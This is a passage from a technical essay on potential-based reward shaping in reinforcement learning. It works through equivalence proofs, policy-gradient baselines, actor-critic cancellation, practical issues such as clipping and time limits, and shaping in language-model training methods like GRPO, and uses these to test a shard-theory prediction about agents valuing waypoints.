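For equal changes to the tables to produce equal behaviour, Wiewiora requires an "advantage-based" policy, in which the probability of each action depends only on the differences between the estimates in that state. An agent meets this condition if it always takes the action with the highest estimate, if it does so except for an occasional random action, or if it gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to its estimate. A rule that made probabilities proportional to the estimates themselves would not meet it. With estimates of 1 and 3, that rule would choose the better action 75% of the time, but adding a potential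 of 2 to both would lower this to 62.5%.

Under an advantage-based policy, the two learners choose each action with the same probability after the same experience. If they also use the same random draws, they choose the same actions, so their experience stays the same. Wiewiora gives the proof only for Q-learning but says it extends to Sarsa and other temporal-difference methods, which learn from the difference between successive predictions.

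*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) objects that shaping and a different starting table of values have the same effect only under "unrealistically strict conditions", namely that both learners see the same sequence of samples. Two learners given the same random draws meet that condition exactly, and with different draws they still have the same chances of every possible course of training. The requirement that the unshaped learner start at Φ matters more, because an ordinary unshaped learner starts at 0 or at small random values. Shaping does change learning compared with an ordinary learner, as the last column of the table shows.

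The starting estimates can greatly affect how long an agent takes to find a goal for the first time. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that this time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the estimates start too low. If they start too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so it tries another.

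Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that a shaping reward's effect depends on the agent's starting value estimates. On a 25 × 25 grid, they used the optimal expected return as the potential, so the best action in every state had a shaped reward of 0 and every other action had a negative one. Agents that started with every estimate at 1 had to try every action, because even the best one turned out worse than estimated. Agents that started at −1 could settle on whichever poor action they tried first, because it looked better than the untried ones. Agents that started at 0 learned quickly, while neither of the other groups had converged after 100,000 training steps.

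Müller and Kudenko show that if all estimates start at the same number, the first update on a step that doesn't end the episode raises the estimate only if the reward is greater than (1 − γ) times that number. A positive reward can therefore make an action less attractive. For example, with γ = 0.9 and a starting estimate of 1, a reward of 0.05 lowers the estimate toward 0.95.

This also explains the effect of tripling the corridor's potential, which makes the potential 2 at s2 and the reward for entering the goal −1. A shaped learner that starts at 0 lowers its estimate for entering the goal. The matching unshaped learner starts with an estimate of 2 for every action at s2. Entering the goal is worth only 1, so it lowers that overestimate by the same amount. Either learner may prefer to quit at s2 for a while, but the first time it quits there, the prediction error is −2.

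### Policy gradients with full returns

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) specifies that Wiewiora's equivalence is a result about values stored in a table. A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so an update for one state also affects others. But in policy-gradient methods, the methods Turner's essay addresses, shaping cancels out in a different way that holds for networks of any size.

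REINFORCE is the simplest of these methods. The agent completes an episode, and the algorithm then goes through the actions it took. For each one, it moves the parameters in the direction that makes that action more probable, by an amount proportional to the return from that step onward. A negative return moves them the opposite way. In symbols, step t contributes

Gₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where Gₜ is the return from step t, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the chosen action, and ∇ log π is the direction in which a small change of parameters most increases the logarithm of that probability.

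The shaped return telescopes from any step in the episode just as it does from the first one:

shaped Gₜ = Gₜ − Φ(sₜ).

The formula in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) also includes a term for the final state's potential, but this term is zero under the theorem's conditions. In the corridor, shaping changes the straight walk's returns from 1, 1 and 1 to 1, 2/3 and 1/3.

The amount subtracted depends on the state but not on the action, which makes it a baseline. According to *Shrinking the Variance* (2025), Ronald Williams introduced baselines in 1992 to make policy updates less noisy without biasing them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the proof that they add no bias. In state s, the potential contributes −Φ(s) × ∇ log π(a | s) to the update for whichever action the agent takes. To find its average effect, weight each action's contribution by the probability of that action and add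 them up:

−Φ(s) × Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s)

The gradient of log π(a | s) is ∇π(a | s)/π(a | s), so each π(a | s) cancels and leaves −Φ(s) × Σ ∇π(a | s). This sum is the gradient of Σ π(a | s), the total probability of all actions. That total is always 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero, so the expression is zero.

The proof does not depend on how the policy calculates its probabilities, so shaped and unshaped training have the same expected update at every setting of the parameters, whether the policy is a table or a large neural network. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) states the condition more generally. A baseline may even be random, provided that it is independent of the action given the current state. A fixed potential of the current state always satisfies this condition.

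With full returns, potential-based shaping is a baseline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that a baseline is "not a reward-shaping term", because it should not change what the agent is optimizing. That distinction is right for shaping in general, but it does not hold in this case.

A single decision at s2 gives a numerical example of the cancellation. Suppose the agent can only step forward or quit there, currently does each half the time, and has one parameter, the log-odds of stepping forward. Then ∇ log π is +1/2 for stepping forward and −1/2 for quitting. The table multiplies these values by the returns for three different potentials at s2.

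| Potential at s2 | Update after stepping forward | Update after quitting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 2 | −1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |

With a potential of 2, an episode in which the agent reaches the goal makes the agent less likely to step forward next time. But an episode in which it quits has a return of −2, which makes quitting less likely and moves the parameter twice as far in the other direction. On average, the agent learns to step forward exactly as fast as it would without shaping.

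This cancellation invalidates a step in the waypoint argument, which relied on the agent getting an update for reaching s2 before it has ever found the goal. Suppose an agent steps from s1 to s2 and then quits. Its shaped rewards are 1/3 and −2/3, so its return from s1 is −1/3, the same as if it had quit at s1. The algorithm therefore gives the agent no credit for reaching the waypoint. As long as the policy has no chance of reaching the goal, the expected update is zero.

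Shaping does change the noise in the updates. In the table, the two possible updates without shaping lie 1/4 above and below their average. A potential of 2/3 reduces this distance to 1/12, while a potential of 2 increases it to 3/4. A potential of 1/2, which is the agent's expected return from s2, would make both updates 1/4 and eliminate the noise. *PhysEDA* (2026), which uses shaping in automated chip design, states more generally that a potential correlated with the original return reduces the variance of the updates, while an unrelated one increases it.

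Runs with and without shaping can differ even when their expected updates are equal. After one noisy update, the two agents have different parameters, so they choose different actions and collect different episodes. These differences can grow, especially if an agent stops trying an action before learning its value. If the algorithm averages over many episodes and takes small steps, the noise matters less and both runs stay close to the same path.

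*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that noise can affect the result. Li and colleagues trained four language models with a separate reward for each token (a word or piece of a word). In their derivation, this reward is a shaped form of an underlying reward, with a value estimate as the potential, and an appendix shows that the two give the same policy gradient up to a baseline. But versions that put the value term back typically scored 2 to 7 percentage points lower when a judge compared their answers with those of the original model. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in the value term, which makes returns vary with position in the text. Their training also limited the size of updates and used other stabilizing techniques, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

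### A critic that includes the potential

Most practical policy-gradient systems are actor-critic methods, in which a critic's value estimates guide updates to the policy (the actor). With these methods, even the noise in the updates can be the same with and without shaping.

Let f(s) be the output of the critic's neural network. In the unshaped run, f(s) is the value estimate, and the prediction error for a step from s to s′ is

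r + γf(s′) − f(s).

In the shaped run, let the estimate be f(s) − Φ(s), so that the program subtracts the known potential from the network's output. The prediction error is then

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[f(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [f(s) − Φ(s)].

The γΦ(s′) in the shaping reward cancels the −γΦ(s′) in the next state's estimate, and the −Φ(s) in the shaping reward cancels the +Φ(s) that comes from subtracting the current state's estimate. This leaves r + γf(s′) − f(s), as in the unshaped run.

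Suppose both runs start with the same parameters and the same random numbers. They take the same first action and compute the same prediction error. The potential has no adjustable parameters, so it does not change the direction in which the critic's parameters should move. The critic and the policy therefore get the same updates in both runs, which begin the next step with identical parameters. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the runs never diverge, apart from rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. This holds even if the actor and critic share part of a network. It also holds if the critic learns from full returns instead of step-by-step errors, because the potential then lowers both the critic's target and its estimate by Φ(s).

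Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give a reading of advantages that explains why this works. Their method, with which they trained simulated robots to run, estimates the advantage of an action by adding up the prediction errors from that step onward:

δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here δₜ is the prediction error at step t, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much later errors count. With λ = 1, the potentials telescope and the sum is the full return minus the critic's estimate, so the expected update is correct however inaccurate the critic is. Lower values of λ reduce noise but introduce bias if the critic is inaccurate. The method uses only prediction errors, so the shaped and unshaped runs agree for every λ if the critic includes the potential.

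Schulman and colleagues point out that each prediction error has the form of a shaped reward. It is the task reward plus γV(s′) − V(s), which is potential-based shaping with the critic's estimate V as the potential. An actor-critic method therefore shapes its rewards even when the designer adds no shaping. If the designer adds a potential Φ, the effective potential is the sum of Φ and the critic's estimate. When the critic estimates V − Φ, this sum is V again because Φ cancels out.

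The corridor agent described earlier steps forward half the time and quits half the time. Without shaping, its step from s1 to s2 has an advantage of 1/4. Shaping with the original potential lowers the expected return to −1/12 at s1 and −1/6 at s2. The step now earns a reward of 1/3, so its advantage is 1/3 − 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4, the same as before. Under the tripled potential, entering the goal from s2 earns a reward of −1, and the expected return at s2 is 1/2 − 2 = −3/2. The advantage of entering the goal is therefore −1 + 3/2 = 1/2, as it was without shaping.

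An ordinary critic does not have the potential built in and usually starts with estimates near 0, so the first step from s1 to s2 gives a prediction error of 1/3 with shaping and 0 without it. If the critic includes the potential, the error is 0 in both cases, and shaping does not help the agent find the goal. So, as in Q-learning, shaping helps an actor-critic agent because its initial estimates leave out the potential.

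### What is left of the shard prediction

The strong version of the shard prediction, that a raw reward at a waypoint builds an influence toward seeking it, is wrong under the exact conditions above. If the critic includes the potential, the shaped and unshaped agents finish training with the same policy network, so neither can be more attracted to a red tile than the other, in the training corridor or anywhere else, even if the potential is tripled. With full returns and no critic, raising the potential at s2 changes the noise in the updates but does not increase the expected push toward s2.

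The case is less clear for Q-learning, where a shaped agent that starts with estimates of 0 learns to approach s2 earlier than an unshaped agent with the same starting estimates. A shard theorist could reasonably see this as the beginning of an attachment to the waypoint, but an unshaped agent that starts with higher estimates approaches s2 just as early, without ever receiving a reward there. The earlier approach comes from the difference between the estimate and the outcome, and a raw reward is only one way to produce that difference.

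Agents might still come to value waypoints. Repeated updates with a positive advantage could build an influence aimed at s2 in both the shaped and the unshaped agent. The derivations show only that the shaping reward doesn't add to this influence.

The weaker claim, that anything that changes the updates can change an agent's influences, has not been refuted, but it is now a claim about starting estimates and noise. Shaping can change which states an agent visits early, and unlucky noise can lead two runs toward different policies. Both effects could alter learned values, but neither would consistently shift them in one direction.

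A shard theorist can reply that the strong version counted the wrong thing. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), says that shards form through reinforcement events. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, their reward centre activates and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. This reads as if the raw reward were the event. The theorist could instead count an event by its advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than the person's usual behaviour in that situation. A smile that the person would have received whatever they did would then not help form a shard.

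This reply has independent support, because it fits the mathematics of the algorithms Turner has in mind. As Schulman and colleagues explain, an update that uses the advantage makes an action more probable exactly when the advantage is positive. The reply also fits Turner's corrected account, in which reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. And it avoids the odd prediction that an agent would learn to dislike a goal with a reward of −1, since entering that goal has a positive advantage.

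But under this reply, the theory no longer predicts a difference between shaped and unshaped agents, which is the prediction that made shaping interesting as a test. The theory now counts events by true advantage, and potential-based shaping leaves the true advantage of every action unchanged. It also predicts that reinforcement fades as the agent improves. Once the corridor agent always steps forward, a forward step has an advantage of zero because it is no better than the agent's usual behaviour, even though the shaping rewards continue to arrive.

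However, the true advantage is unavailable to the algorithm, so it updates the policy with an estimate. If the theorist counts events by estimated advantage, shaping can still affect an agent's values to the extent that it changes those estimates during training.

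## When does shaping change the updates in practice?

Ordinary training programs often meet none of the conditions under which shaping cancels out of the updates. Their critics start near zero, their episodes stop at a time limit, and they rescale rewards and gradients. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) notes that shaped policies converge to the same optimum as unshaped ones but "differ during the learning process". For the shard argument, it matters whether the difference is a push toward high-potential states, which could build an attachment to waypoints, or added noise, which can change how a run ends but favours no particular state.

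### A critic that has not learned the shift

Generalized advantage estimation, the method of Schulman and colleagues, adds up prediction errors with weights that shrink by γλ per step. Suppose a designer adds shaping, and the critic's estimates are still the same as in an unshaped run, because the critic has not yet learned that every state's expected return fell by Φ(s). Each prediction error then changes by the shaping reward alone. The estimated advantage at step t changes by

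[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] + γλ[γΦ(sₜ₊₂) − Φ(sₜ₊₁)] + (γλ)²[γΦ(sₜ₊₃) − Φ(sₜ₊₂)] + …

Every potential after the first appears twice, once when the agent enters the state and once when it leaves. For the state k steps ahead, the two weights are (γλ)ᵏ⁻¹γ and −(γλ)ᵏ, which add up to (γλ)ᵏ⁻¹γ(1 − λ). The whole change is therefore

−Φ(sₜ) + Σ (γλ)ᵏ⁻¹ γ(1 − λ) Φ(sₜ₊ₖ), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

The −Φ(sₜ) at the front is a baseline and adds only noise, but the sum depends on where the agent goes next. It equals the return from a bonus of γ(1 − λ)Φ(s′) on every step, discounted by γλ. That is direct shaping, which the 1999 theorem does not cover. So when the critic lags, part of the potential-based reward acts as a direct one, and that part is larger when λ is lower.

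If the critic outputs zero everywhere in the corridor with γ = 1 and potentials of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, shaping raises the advantage of the first step on the straight walk by (1 − λ)(1/3 + λ × 2/3). The increase is 0.048 at λ = 0.95, a common setting, and 0.333 at λ = 0.

The same push affects an agent that has never found the goal. The table gives the advantage the algorithm would estimate for each of two choices such an agent has at s1.

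| λ | Step to s2, then quit | Quit at s1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.333 | −0.333 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.300 | −0.333 | 0.033 |
| 0 | 0.333 | −0.333 | 0.667 |

When λ is below 1 and the critic is untrained, the agent gets credit for reaching the waypoint. The step of the waypoint argument that failed under the exact conditions therefore holds in this case.

The push fades as the critic learns. If the critic has learned a fraction c of the shift, (1 − c)Φ replaces Φ throughout the formula. At c = 0.9, the first step's gain at λ = 0.95 falls from 0.048 to 0.005. A tabular critic that learns from full returns at a rate of 0.1 closes a tenth of the remaining gap on each visit to a state, so about 10% is left after 22 visits. The push lasts longest in states the agent seldom reaches, which early in training tend to be the high-potential states near the goal.

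*When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) comes close to a direct comparison. It trained five pairs of PPO agents on a simulated trading game whose best strategy is known. Both agents in a pair had the same initial weights, market data and settings, but one received shaping with the exact optimal expected return as its potential. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and helped in only three of the five pairs. It also increased the spread of rewards from step to step by about 75%, so it changed the learning signal substantially without reliably changing the result. Five pairs are too few to exclude a moderate effect, and payoffs would not reveal differences between policies that earn the same payoff.

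### What the critic can represent

The push fades completely only if the critic can represent the shift. Suppose the critic must give all three squares of the corridor the same value. For an agent that always steps forward, the unshaped expected returns are 1, 1 and 1, which this critic can match. With shaping they are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, and the best it can do is their average, 2/3. The part of the potential that the critic cannot represent is then −1/3 at s0, 0 at s1 and 1/3 at s2. With any λ below 1, the agent keeps getting a small push toward s2, however long it trains.

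Critics used in practice are less crude, but some of this effect will remain with any network that does not fully separate states. After proving the result for tabular agents, Wiewiora suggested that shaping might help agents with a restricted representation of the state, and left that case to future research.

Many programs also let the critic and the policy share the lower layers of one network, so what the critic has to predict affects which features are available to the policy. The unshaped critic in the example can ignore the agent's position, because all three returns are equal. The shaped critic has to tell the squares apart, so training builds position into the shared layers. If s2 has a red tile and a high potential, shaping also encourages an ordinary critic to detect red tiles, which it would otherwise have no need to do. Shaping can also leave the critic with nothing to learn,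 as when a potential of 1 in every square makes all the shaped returns 0.

A feature for red tiles makes it easier for the policy to learn a preference for them or an aversion to them, but it is not itself a preference. Unlike the push from a lagging critic, this effect need not fade, because the critic must keep producing the shifted estimates for as long as shaping lasts. There seems to be no direct test of whether shaping changes behaviour through shared layers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

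### Exploration

Müller and Kudenko's first grid experiment showed how much the effect of shaping on exploration depends on the starting estimates. As a remedy, they propose adding the constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, which adds b to each reward except the one on the last step. To make the starting estimates fit the task, they set b = (1 − γ) × (starting estimate) − (ordinary step reward). For any b, the shifted potential ranks the non-terminal states in the same order and satisfies the theorem.

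One test of the remedy used tabular Q-learning on a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.95 and a potential that rises toward the goal. The starting estimates were −1, 0 or 1, for which the formula gives shifts of −0.05, 0 and 0.05 per step. For each estimate, only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. With the others, performance did not improve at all. A difference of 0.05 per step was enough to prevent learning in that time, although under the theorem it does not change which policy is optimal.

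The sign of the shift can determine whether shaping helps or hurts learning. In Cart Pole, a standard test, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and receives a reward of 1 for every step until the pole tips too far or the cart leaves the track. Müller and Kudenko trained a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table) with γ = 0.99 and a potential that is highest when the pole is vertical. It learned faster and better than without shaping when the shift was zero or negative, but its scores stayed close to zero with every positive shift they tried. A likely reason is that a shift of b = 1 lowers every non-terminal potential by 100, so dropping the pole immediately gives the agent a shaping reward of around 100. Keeping the pole upright is still worth more in the long run, but the network's initial estimates, which lie between −1 and 1, don't yet reflect that.

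In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, a shift of 1 worked best. Müller and Kudenko attribute this to the shift cancelling the task's penalty of −1 per step. It may also matter that, apart from the time limit, an episode can end only at the goal, so a large reward for ending mostly rewards success. In both tasks, the shift made endings attractive rather than drawing the agent to high-potential states, and the consequences depended on which endings were easy to find.

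*RECREG* (2026), a paper on keeping agents safe while they learn, also found that the choice of potential matters. On one grid world, an automatically generated potential made learning slightly unstable, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. With a different learning method, the policy collapsed into the safest behaviour, which earned no reward. Another shaping scheme of the same family improved both learners. The experiment does not separate the possible causes, but it shows that an agent can learn a policy far from the optimal one even when shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

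### Time limits, clipping and rescaling

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) says that the only requirement on the potential in tasks of finite length is that it be zero at terminal states. Meeting this requirement preserves the optimal policy, but a time limit can still disrupt learning if the agent cannot observe how much time is left. Müller and Kudenko reran their grid experiment with a reward of −1 per step and episodes of at most 250 steps. For a starting estimate of 0, the matching shift is now b = 1, which lowers every non-terminal potential by 20. When time runs out, the potential jumps to zero, so the last step earns a shaping reward of roughly 20 wherever the agent is.

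Some of Müller and Kudenko's runs converged very quickly. In others, the agent got stuck moving in and out of a square where an earlier episode had timed out. The state did not include the time, so the agent credited the square with a reward that came from the timeout. Müller and Kudenko expect that random exploration would eventually free such an agent, though perhaps only after much longer training.

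Other programs treat a time limit as an interruption and add γ times the estimated return of the next state to the target, as if the episode had continued. The potential of the next state must then keep its usual value, because the critic's estimate already contains −Φ(s′). If a program estimates the future return but also sets the potential to zero, the target has an extra −γΦ(s′), and the agent learns that running out of time in a high-potential state is bad. More training reinforces this because the error is in the target itself.

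Clipping, which cuts off rewards outside a fixed range, can do more damage. With the corridor's potential tripled, the straight walk earns 1, 1 and −1, and quitting at s2 earns −2. If the program limits every reward to between −1 and 1, quitting also earns −1. An agent that walks to s2 and quits then gets the same total, 1, as one that reaches the goal, so it no longer has any reason to enter the goal. Suppose the agent could also move from s2 straight back to s0. That move should earn −2, but clipping would raise it to −1, and the agent would gain 1 on every lap. This would be the bicycle problem again, even though the reward was potential-based before clipping.

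Clipping the task's own reward before adding the shaping reward avoids these errors, but may change the task. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) left their game rewards unclipped because clipping would erase the difference between rewards of 1,000 and 2,000. Instead, they divided all game rewards by 1,000, which preserves their relative sizes.

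Dividing rewards by a fixed number is harmless, but many programs divide by a running estimate of how much rewards or returns vary. If that estimate changes between entering a state and leaving it, the two potential terms no longer cancel exactly, though the error shrinks as the estimate settles. Shaping can have a larger effect by making rewards vary more, which causes the program to scale everything down, including the task reward. If shaping increased the spread of rewards by 75%, as in the trading game, a program that divides by that spread would shrink the task reward to 57% of its former size. Any term that the program does not rescale, such as a bonus for acting randomly, would then count for more relative to the task reward. That changes the policy, but it does not single out waypoints.

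The noise that shaping adds or removes can also affect optimizers, which turn gradients into parameter changes. Adam, for example, divides the recent average of each parameter's gradient by the root mean square of that gradient. For the one-parameter agent's decision at s2, the average update with full returns is 1/4 whatever the potential, but Adam's typical step is about 0.71 times the learning rate without shaping, 0.95 times with a potential of 2/3 at s2, and 0.32 times with a potential of 2. The agent therefore learns to step forward three times as fast with the moderate potential as with the large one. Averaging over large batches reduces the difference. In a network with many parameters, Adam rescales each one separately, so shaping can also change the direction of the whole update, but not toward high-potential states in particular.

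### Potentials that change during training

When the potential changes during learning, shaping still preserves the optimal policies, but Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that no choice of initial value estimates can then reproduce its effect. The result for full returns still holds. After the terms cancel, shaping only subtracts the potential that the agent's state had when the agent arrived. That amount doesn't depend on what the agent does next, so it is still a baseline.

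Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), use the agent's own current value estimate as the potential. They prove that the method converges when the estimates are in a table, and they report faster training on Atari games. For Q-learning, its effect is easy to work out. Write V(s) for the highest estimate in state s. The shaping reward is γV(s′) − V(s), and Q-learning adds another γV(s′) for the future, so the target is

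r + 2γV(s′) − V(s).

In the corridor with a learning rate of 0.1, the first visit to the goal raises the estimate at s2 to 0.1. On the next walk, the step from s1 to s2 produces a prediction error of 0.2, compared with 0.1 for an unshaped learner, so reaching the goal initially has twice the effect on earlier estimates. The estimates eventually settle at half the optimal expected return, and the agent prefers the right actions.

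Mistakes also spread twice as strongly. The shaping pushes the agent toward states it already rates highly, even if those ratings are wrong. If the agent overestimates s2, the potential there is also too high, which draws the agent to s2 even more. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop, since the agent learns its estimates from rewards that depend on those estimates. It suggests taking the potential from a slower copy of the network or updating it less often, but presents these as ideas for designers, not established solutions.

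Exploration bonuses are harder to convert into potentials because they usually depend on what the agent has seen before. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) give the agent such a bonus as usual, then subtract it later in the episode, either on the last step or after a fixed delay. They increase the subtracted amount to make up for discounting, and prove that this method preserves the optimal policies if the bonus doesn't depend on later actions.

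One experiment tested shaping in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was larger for places the agent had visited less often in that episode. "Normalized" versions first subtract the average bonus. The table gives the results for PPO agents with γ = 0.995 and a bonus weight of 0.02.

| Treatment of the bonus | Training steps to converge (millions) | Final steps per episode |
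|---|---|---|
| No bonus | never | 635 |
| Bonus, never deducted | 2.88 | 60.5 |
| Deducted at the end, normalized | 1.67 | 51.8 |
| Deducted at the end, not normalized | never | 636 |
| Deducted after 10 steps, normalized | 1.50 | 37.1 |
| Deducted after 10 steps, not normalized | 1.17 | 37.6 |
| Deducted after 1 step, normalized | 2.62 | 36.3 |
| Deducted after 1 step, not normalized | never | 635 |

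The six versions with a deduction have the same optimal policies, but after ten million steps, three of them produced a nearly direct route, one produced a route about 40% longer, and two produced no solution. Forbes and colleagues report the spread across parallel copies of the environment, so separate training runs might vary more than the table shows.

Their explanation concerns what an agent learns before it can predict the deductions. If bonuses arrive throughout an episode and a large deduction comes at the end, the agent at first learns that places it reaches late are bad and places near the start are good. In an exploration task, this is often the reverse of the truth. The proof implies that the agent will eventually unlearn it. But the bonus stops guiding the agent once it can predict the deduction, so the method also relies on the critic learning slowly, and delays the deduction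 for that purpose.

Forbes and colleagues then tested the conversions in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent can play for a very long time without scoring. Their bonus, random network distillation, rewards the agent for reaching screens that a separate network predicts poorly. When the deduction came on the last step, the agent never scored. Episodes can last 4,500 steps, and with γ = 0.99 the final deduction has to be about 10¹⁹ times as large as the original bonuses. Forbes and colleagues observed rewards of that size. The updates drove the probability of standing still to 1 almost at once, and the agent stopped exploring. They ran each end-of-episode version only once, but the failure is unsurprising given the size of the deduction.

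Deducting each bonus one step later avoided the explosion, but the agent scored significantly lower than with the plain bonus over ten runs of each version (p = 0.009 with normalization and 0.031 without). Fading the bonus out by the middle of training also lowered scores, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.059), and scores fell sharply as the bonus approached zero. The method that beat the plain bonus (p = 0.038) gives the bonus in full at first, then phases in a correction that applies only where the bonus would reverse the critic's estimate of whether an action is better than the policy's average. This method is not potential-based, and its guarantee depends on accurate value estimates.

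Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object to deducting everything at the end of an episode, because what the agent learned in that episode is still useful in the next one. They let the potential depend on the agent's entire history since training began, and they don't reset it between episodes. The shaping rewards in an episode then add up to a total that includes the final potential, which depends on the agent's behaviour, so the shaped task favours policies that raise the potential. They prove that this advantage approaches zero over time if the potential has an upper limit and never falls, because its increases must eventually become negligible.

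One study compared several rewards for a PPO agent in Mountain Car. Directly rewarding distance from the bottom of the valley taught the agent to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential preserved the optimal policy but did not help, possibly because every climb led to a penalty when the car rolled back. When the potential was instead a smoothed version of the greatest distance reached so far in training, the agent explored further and reached the goal sooner. This potential pushes the agent to climb higher until there are no new heights to reach.

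### Which effects outlast training

More training doesn't fix some of these departures, because they change the problem the algorithm is solving. Clipping the combined reward, leaving a nonzero potential at a terminal state and mishandling a time limit can all do this. A critic that can't represent the potential has a similar effect when λ is below 1. Any resulting preference for high-potential states can be permanent.

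The effects of a lagging critic, poorly matched starting estimates, altered step sizes and a moving potential that settles down should disappear from the agent's training behaviour. This assumes that the agent keeps trying every relevant action, that its estimates can become accurate, and that training lasts long enough. The agent in Montezuma's Revenge stopped trying every relevant action within a few updates. Its failure shows that a reward that is neutral in theory can still have a lasting effect if a single update is large enough to end exploration.

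For a shard theorist, the lagging critic is the most promising of these mechanisms because it strengthens steps toward waypoints early in training, before the agent has learned the goal. This strengthening stops when the critic catches up, but in the corridor nothing reverses its earlier effects, because visiting the waypoint there doesn't reduce the agent's return.

In the corridor, the lagging critic's effect is small. At λ = 0.95, the push in favour of stepping from s1 to s2 over quitting starts at 0.033 and, with the table critic above, shrinks by a tenth with each visit to s2, so the pushes total 0.33. For an agent that steps forward half the time, the true difference in value between those two actions is 0.5, and this counts on every visit once the agent has found the goal. The lagging critic therefore adds less in total than a single visit does after that point. Its effect would matter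 more with a larger potential, a slower critic or a lower λ (at λ = 0 the push starts out twenty times as large), and most in a task where the agent trains for a long time before it first reaches the goal.

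## Does the guarantee hold when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

Several methods for training language models have no critic, so they have no value estimates that could lag behind the shaping. If such a method gives each response one total score, potential-based shaping doesn't change any of the updates. But much of the published work that draws on the 1999 theorem assigns credit step by step, which can change the updates even when each extra reward is a difference in potential.

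### Text as a decision process

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe text generation as a decision process. The state is all the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. The new state is the old text with that token added, so the transition is deterministic. The response ends when the model writes a stop token or reaches the length limit, and the discount factor γ is usually 1. Even the small model GPT-2, with 50,257 possible tokens and room for 512, has 50,257⁵¹² states, which is too many for any model to learn a separate value for each.

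A language model can't return to an earlier state and collect the same reward again the way the bicycle agent did, because its text only grows. But it can collect more reward by writing extra steps if each one earns a bonus.

The task's own reward normally comes at the end. It may be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a score from a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. Process rewards also score the intermediate steps. A natural potential for a partial answer is the model's chance of reaching a correct answer from there. *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) estimates this chance by having the model complete the same partial answer several times and counting the correct completions.

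Suppose this chance is 0.5 at the prompt, 0.7 after the first step and 0.9 after the second, and the third step gives the correct answer. The potential then drops to zero, so the three steps earn 0.2, 0.2 and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Together they earn 0.5, the original reward of 1 minus the potential of the prompt. If the third step gives a wrong answer, it earns −0.9 and the total is −0.5.

The theorem's conditions still apply, as *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) notes for potentials that depend on the whole history of an exchange.

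### One total score per response

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the critic with a comparison between responses. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in the paper's main run, and each gets a score. The advantage of response i is

(Rᵢ − average score in the group) / standard deviation of the scores,

and every token in the response gets this same advantage.

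With shaping, the total for response i is Rᵢ − Φ(prompt). All the responses share the prompt, so the group average also falls by Φ(prompt), the standard deviation stays the same, and no update changes. For example, if the prompt has a potential of 0.5, scores of 1, 1 and 0 become 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, but they still lie 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3 from their average.

Even the noise is the same, unlike with REINFORCE, so shaped and unshaped runs with the same random numbers produce the same model, apart from rounding errors. This holds for any network and any potential, however misleading. Shaping therefore can't speed up learning, because adding up the step rewards discards the information they carried. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't affect the cancellation, because GRPO puts it in the training loss, where it depends on token probabilities and not on rewards.

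The cancellation requires a final potential of zero. Otherwise the total includes Φ(finished response), and GRPO trains the model to raise it. Designers may want such a bonus. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to judge the quality of reasoning separately from the correctness of the answer, and they report gains of up to 3.9% from using its scores in reinforcement learning. If a designer used a score like this as a potential and did not set it to zero at the end, the best response would depend on the judged quality of the reasoning as well as on correctness.

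### Step rewards normalized before they are summed

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that process supervision needs a different version of GRPO. The version in *DeepSeekMath* pools the step rewards of all responses in the group, subtracts their mean from each one and divides by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of these normalized rewards from its own step through the end of the response.

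The paper applies this formula to scores from a process reward model. If the step rewards are potential-based instead, the original rewards and potentials still telescope, but m is subtracted once for every step. For a token in a step that starts from state s, the advantage is

(R − Φ(s) − m × number of steps left) / standard deviation of the step rewards.

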